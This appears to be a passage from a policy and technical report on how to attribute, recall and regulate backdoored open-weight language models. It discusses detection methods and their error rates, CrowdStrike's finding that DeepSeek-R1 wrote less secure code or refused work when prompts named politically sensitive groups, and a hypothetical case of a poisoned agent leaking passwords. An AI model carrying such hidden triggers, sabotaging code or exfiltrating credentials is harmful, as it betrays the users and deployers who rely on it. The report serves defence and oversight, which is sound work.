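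Investigators can also favour evidence they can reproduce. If D's compression script puts the same backdoor into a clean model, the script is capable of causing it, regardless of the labels or scores. If the backdoor disappears when a developer retrains without one supplier's data, that data contributed to it. Neither experiment rules out planted evidence, since an intruder could have replaced D's script or an impostor could have submitted poisoned data in the supplier's name. But the planted script or data would have to help produce the backdoor, which requires more skill and access than planting a misleading label.

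### Which attackers researchers have tested

The table compares the main methods against three attackers: a supplier who controls some of the training data, the operator of a training or merging stage, and a republisher who alters a finished model. "Tested" means the experiments included an attacker who tried to defeat that kind of check. "Partly tested" means the experiments included real backdoors but no deliberate attempt to evade the check. "Untested" means none of the experiments described so far covered that combination of method and attacker.

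| Method | Data supplier | Stage operator | Republisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and forgetting, by Shan and colleagues | Tested on classifiers: at least 94% precision in the detailed results | Untested: the operator can withhold data or edit weights | Does not apply if only the weights or files changed |
| CodeTracer, by Gao and colleagues | Tested on one type of flaw: missed 2% to 5% of poisoned files | Untested, for the same reasons | Does not apply if only the weights or files changed |
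| Influence functions | Untested | Tested on linear classifiers by Yadav and colleagues: 64% to 88% of chosen examples moved to first place | Untested |
| Neural Cleanse and similar detectors | Untested | Tested on image classifiers by Choudhary and colleagues: little better than guessing | The same test applies |
| Looking for edited weights without the original | Untested | Partly tested by Zeng and colleagues: 56% to 91% of edited models found | The same test applies |
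| Comparing weights with the previous version | Untested | Untested as a way to identify the stage | Untested as a way to identify the stage |
| Repeating a stage on a clean model | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Checking training steps with PoTS | Does not identify a supplier when the operator reports poisoned data truthfully | Tested on small models: detected most substituted batches, but can miss direct edits | Does not apply without a training run |
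| Signed build records | Untested | A real attack on Red Hat packages produced valid records for malicious releases | Untested |

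## How much evidence justifies an accusation or a recall of open-weight models?

A search that classifies almost every file correctly can still be wrong about most of the files it flags. CodeTracer searches a code model's fine-tuning data for files with the same flaw as a bad completion. In one test by Gao and colleagues, it correctly classified 99.95% of a set of 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, and it found nearly all the poisoned files. But it also flagged 40 clean files, so about two in three of the files it flagged were clean.

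### Why an accurate search accuses mostly innocent files

Precision, the share of flagged files that are poisoned, depends on how much poison there is to find:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r N_p}{r N_p + f N_c}$$

N_p and N_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean files, r is recall, and f is the share of clean files that the method wrongly flags. In this test, r was 0.99 and f was 40 in 80,000, or 0.05%. The method flagged 19.8 poisoned files (an average over ten runs) and 40 clean ones, which gives a precision of 33%. If nobody had poisoned the data, the method might still have flagged about 40 clean files.

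Gao's group ran 24 tests of this kind. Twenty-one of them used 20 poisoned files, and in those tests 56% to 78% of the flagged files were innocent. In the other three, the attack required 140 poisoned files, and only 17% to 28% of the flagged files were innocent, mainly because there were more poisoned files to find.

Those percentages come from the paper's table of false positives. Its table of overall accuracy agrees with the 40-file example but implies at least 20 more mistakes in four of the other tests. In one of the tests with 140 poisoned files, the false-positive table gives 28 wrongly flagged files, but the accuracy table implies about 165 if the extra mistakes were all clean files wrongly flagged. Clean files would then make up 55% of the flagged files instead of 17%.

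Rounding can hide the problem. For the test with 8 million clean files, the paper gives a false-positive rate of 0.00, which could mean anything below 0.5%. CodeTracer normally passes only 500 files to the language model that makes the final decision, so it could have flagged at most about 480 innocent ones. If it had flagged that many, the rate would still have rounded to 0.00, but precision would have been about 4%.

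### From suspicious files to a suspicious supplier

A developer is more likely to accuse a supplier than to blame a single file, and grouping the flagged files by supplier can make the evidence much stronger. The table below applies CodeTracer's error rates from the 40-file test to invented suppliers, with a total of 80,000 clean files in every case.

| Assumed suppliers | Who supplied the 20 poisoned files | Expected flags for each guilty supplier | Expected flags for an innocent supplier |
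|---|---|---|---|
| 80 suppliers with 1,000 clean files each | One of them | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| 80 suppliers with 1,000 clean files each | 20 of them, one file each | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One with 40,000 clean files, 40 with 1,000 each | A small supplier | 20.3 | 20 for the large one, 0.5 for a small one |
| One with 40,000 clean files, 40 with 1,000 each | The large supplier | 39.8 | 0.5 |

The first case is close to conclusive if the mistakes are random. An innocent supplier with 1,000 files would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more flags, so 20 would be very hard to explain as bad luck.

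Grouping helps little if the attacker spreads the poison across 20 accounts. Nearly all 20 would have at least one flag, but so would about 24 of the 60 innocent accounts.

In the third case, a count would make the large innocent supplier look as bad as the attacker. The developer should instead compare rates, which are about 2% for the attacker and 0.05% for the large supplier. In the last case, though, comparing rates doesn't reveal the attacker, because the large supplier's rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.1%. An innocent supplier could reach that rate if the flaw were twice as common in its code.

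CodeTracer's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because it flags careless code as well as malicious code. A supplier that copied one insecure function into 20 files could get 20 flags without having poisoned anything. Checking those files for the trigger and retraining the model without them would help distinguish careless code from poisoned code, but wouldn't show what the supplier intended.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the problem of intent

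DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it can be to infer a developer's purpose from a model's behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

The security company's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with one of 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer. They sent each prompt five times and used another language model to judge the code. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

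The share of answers containing vulnerable code rose from 19% with no added description to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounds this 43% relative increase up to "almost 50%".

Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent and the baseline also came from 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions, a few gaps this large would not be surprising. The better evidence is that the effect recurred across related topics. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

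The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to help. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

None of this shows why the code got worse. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to tell, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the model may have learned to associate certain names with something bad when DeepSeek trained it to follow the political rules that Chinese law imposes on AI services. The insecure code would then be a side effect, similar to the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues described. Lawfare calls this explanation speculation, which is fair because CrowdStrike did not test it.

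It is also unknown whether the association came from the pretraining text, later training or both. DeepSeek also published V3-Base, the model it trained further to make R1, so investigators could test it on the same tasks. If V3-Base showed the same pattern, the cause would probably lie in pretraining. If it did not, later training would be the more likely cause. The comparison would need care because a base model follows instructions less reliably.

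R1 does not fit the usual definition of a backdoor very well either, because it often writes vulnerable code without any trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes three cases: released models that show security-relevant behaviour, released models confirmed to be malicious, and backdoors that researchers planted in a laboratory. R1 belongs in the first group. The paper also rejects a developer's nationality as evidence of a backdoor, partly because a fine-tuner, a quantizer or someone who poisoned the data could have inserted it.

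Even clear evidence that a behaviour entered during a company's post-training would not prove that the company intended it. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that some post-training data is public, so an outsider could poison it without access to the company's systems.

### What each decision needs

CrowdStrike's findings are enough for a company to test R1 carefully before using it for sensitive code, but they would not support a public claim of sabotage. The difference comes from the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a suspicion is correct, L the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would cause if it is not. Acting does more good than harm on average when

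$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If leaving a backdoored model online for a week would do 50 times as much harm as withholding a clean one, the host should withhold the file when the probability of a backdoor is above about 2%. If wrongly naming a culprit would do nine times as much harm as failing to name a guilty one, the accuser should be more than 90% sure. These ratios are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure, but they show why the same evidence can justify one step and not another. A developer could reasonably delete all 60 files that CodeTracer flagged, since 40 clean files are a small loss from 80,000, but could not reasonably accuse 60 programmers on the same evidence.

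The five-party example involves several decisions of this kind:

| Decision | What the evidence should show | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| E stops using D's file | The agent leaked passwords and the file may be the reason | Where the cause entered |
| The host blocks downloads during a review | Somebody else can reproduce the leak with the same file, or E's logs make it credible | The stage and the person |
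| The host withdraws related models | Which of them contain the cause or respond to the trigger | The person |
| The host suspends D's account for now | The account uploaded the file and may upload more | Whether D was malicious, careless or hacked |
| Somebody publicly names a culprit | The stage, the file, the account and the person, with accident and stolen credentials ruled out | Very little |

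Software hosts already respond to an attack before they know who is responsible. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the campaign that hit Red Hat's packages reached Microsoft on 5 June 2026. Someone used a contributor's compromised account to change one of Microsoft's code repositories on GitHub. The change would steal the credentials of any programmer who opened the repository in certain coding tools. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations.

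Microsoft restored the repositories after a review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content, according to its statement in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. The shutdown must have inconvenienced people who relied on clean code, but it was reversible and didn't require anyone to identify the attacker first. A public accusation against the contributor would have been much harder to reverse and would probably have been wrong.

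### Withdrawing a model that people have already copied

A host such as Hugging Face can take D's repository offline or put a warning on its page. It should keep the withdrawn files and upload logs for investigators, and reserve the repository's name so that nobody can publish another model under it. A clean malware scan doesn't justify leaving the file up, because these scanners look only for code that runs when somebody loads a model (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026).

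If the backdoor came from A, it might also be in every model that others built from A's release, and those models would remain available after the host withdrew A's repository. There can be well over a hundred of them, as in the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1. The host could begin with the models whose pages name A's as their base. To find the others, it would have to compare weights, because a list of forbidden hashes would miss modified copies.

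Being related to a backdoored model is a reason to test a model, but not to condemn it permanently. Fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor from some descendants, while in others a dormant backdoor may have become active. The host could block descendants that respond to the trigger, warn people about those it has not tested, and let their developers submit evidence.

Distillation adds models to the list. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. That version started from Llama's weights, so a search for models with R1's weights would miss it.

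A host can stop new downloads of a model, but it can't delete copies that people have saved on their own machines. Nor can it notify everyone who has a copy, because people can download most public models without logging in, and others may have republished the file elsewhere. A notice to the account holders it can identify should therefore include the file's hash and the names of known copies. It should also include a way to test for the backdoor, unless releasing the test would help attackers.

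Someone who cannot immediately replace a saved copy can still limit what it does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a model on a machine with no network access cannot send information out by itself. E should block the agent's outgoing connections and change every password the agent could read. E should also check the agent's memory and add-ons, since replacing the model would not remove malicious instructions stored there.

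Repairing the model is harder than withdrawing it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) contrasts weights with an agent's memory, which can be inspected entry by entry and restored to a clean state. The paper calls for removal methods that come with verifiable evidence that the backdoor is gone. Until such evidence exists, returning to an earlier version is safer than trusting a repaired one, provided the earlier version does not contain a dormant form of the same backdoor.

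Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can spot edits made with the Lazarus technique. The same researchers' advice appears in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. A host could follow that advice by having an AI auditor examine suspicious uploads, but should not clear a model just because the auditor finds nothing, because one auditor in the Lazarus tests missed many edited models.

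*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's commands. A recall may therefore have to include a dataset. Withdrawing B's model would do little for other developers who had fine-tuned on the same poisoned examples, and they might not know their own models were affected.

### Legal duties that do not depend on finding the attacker

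Laws can assign responsibility by role, so regulators do not have to wait for an investigation that may never succeed. The EU AI Act does this for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop such a model and put it on the European market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a genuinely open licence, and publish its weights, architecture and information about its use, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of those models must also test them, protect them against tampering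 and report serious incidents.

These documents would give an investigator limited help. The public summary describes where the training data came from but does not contain the examples or identify who supplied each one. The exemption also removes the duty to keep technical documentation for many of the open-weight models that others modify most freely.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall by A would not delete D's compressed copies. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. To fine A, the Commission would have to show that A failed in its own duties, but not that A inserted the backdoor. Even if an outsider poisoned A's data, A could be at fault for failing to protect a systemic-risk model.

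Much less of the Act applies to B, C and D. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. Most fine-tuning, merging and compression falls far below that threshold, as does editing a few neurons. The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is.

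Hugging Face's duties as a host come mainly from the EU's Digital Services Act, and it does not become a model's provider just because somebody uploads the model there. A host can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is storing illegal content and fails to act quickly. Whether a backdoored model counts as illegal content would depend on other laws. A host must also give uploaders reasons when it removes their files. A careful notice would give the observed behaviour as the reason and leave out the uploader's motives.

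Compensation raises a different problem, because the injured person may not know which company caused the fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if a company refuses. But only individuals can claim, so E could not recover its business losses this way. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

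The closest US federal rules govern what the government buys. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act allows officials to exclude or remove a product because of the risk that someone could sabotage it or add an unwanted function. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the government does not have to prove that sabotage occurred. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Such an exclusion reflects how much risk the government will accept from a supplier and is not evidence that R1 contains a deliberate backdoor.

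In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew a rule that had required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, and left agencies to decide what assurance to ask for. An agency can still demand a bill of materials or signed build records in its contracts.

### Which party should carry which duty

Mistakes by the original developer, A, can spread to every model built from its release, and only A has its training data and checkpoints. It therefore makes sense to require A to preserve them, sign what it publishes and respond to credible reports. But holding A responsible for everything strangers later do to its weights would punish it for changes it could neither see nor prevent, and might discourage open releases.

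Modifiers are better placed to explain those changes. D knows which file it compressed and can easily publish that file's hash. A rule could require every modifier, regardless of computing power, to publish a signed record of the parent file. A malicious modifier could lie, and an anonymous one might ignore the rule, but a host could give honest developers a reason to comply by refusing to promote models without that record.

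The host can enforce such a rule for thousands of modifiers at once and act faster than a court. It could reasonably have a duty to preserve evidence, investigate credible reports, warn people downstream and give uploaders a way to appeal. The host shouldn't have to guarantee that every model is safe, because no available test could show that.

E, the deployer, knows less than anyone about how the model was made, but it decided what the agent could access. If the agent had been unable to read the password file or contact unknown servers, the same backdoor would have done far less damage, whoever inserted it. This is a strong reason to make deployers limit an agent's access and log what it does. But it doesn't justify making them pay for all the damage, because A, B, C and D would then have little incentive to keep the records that E needs.
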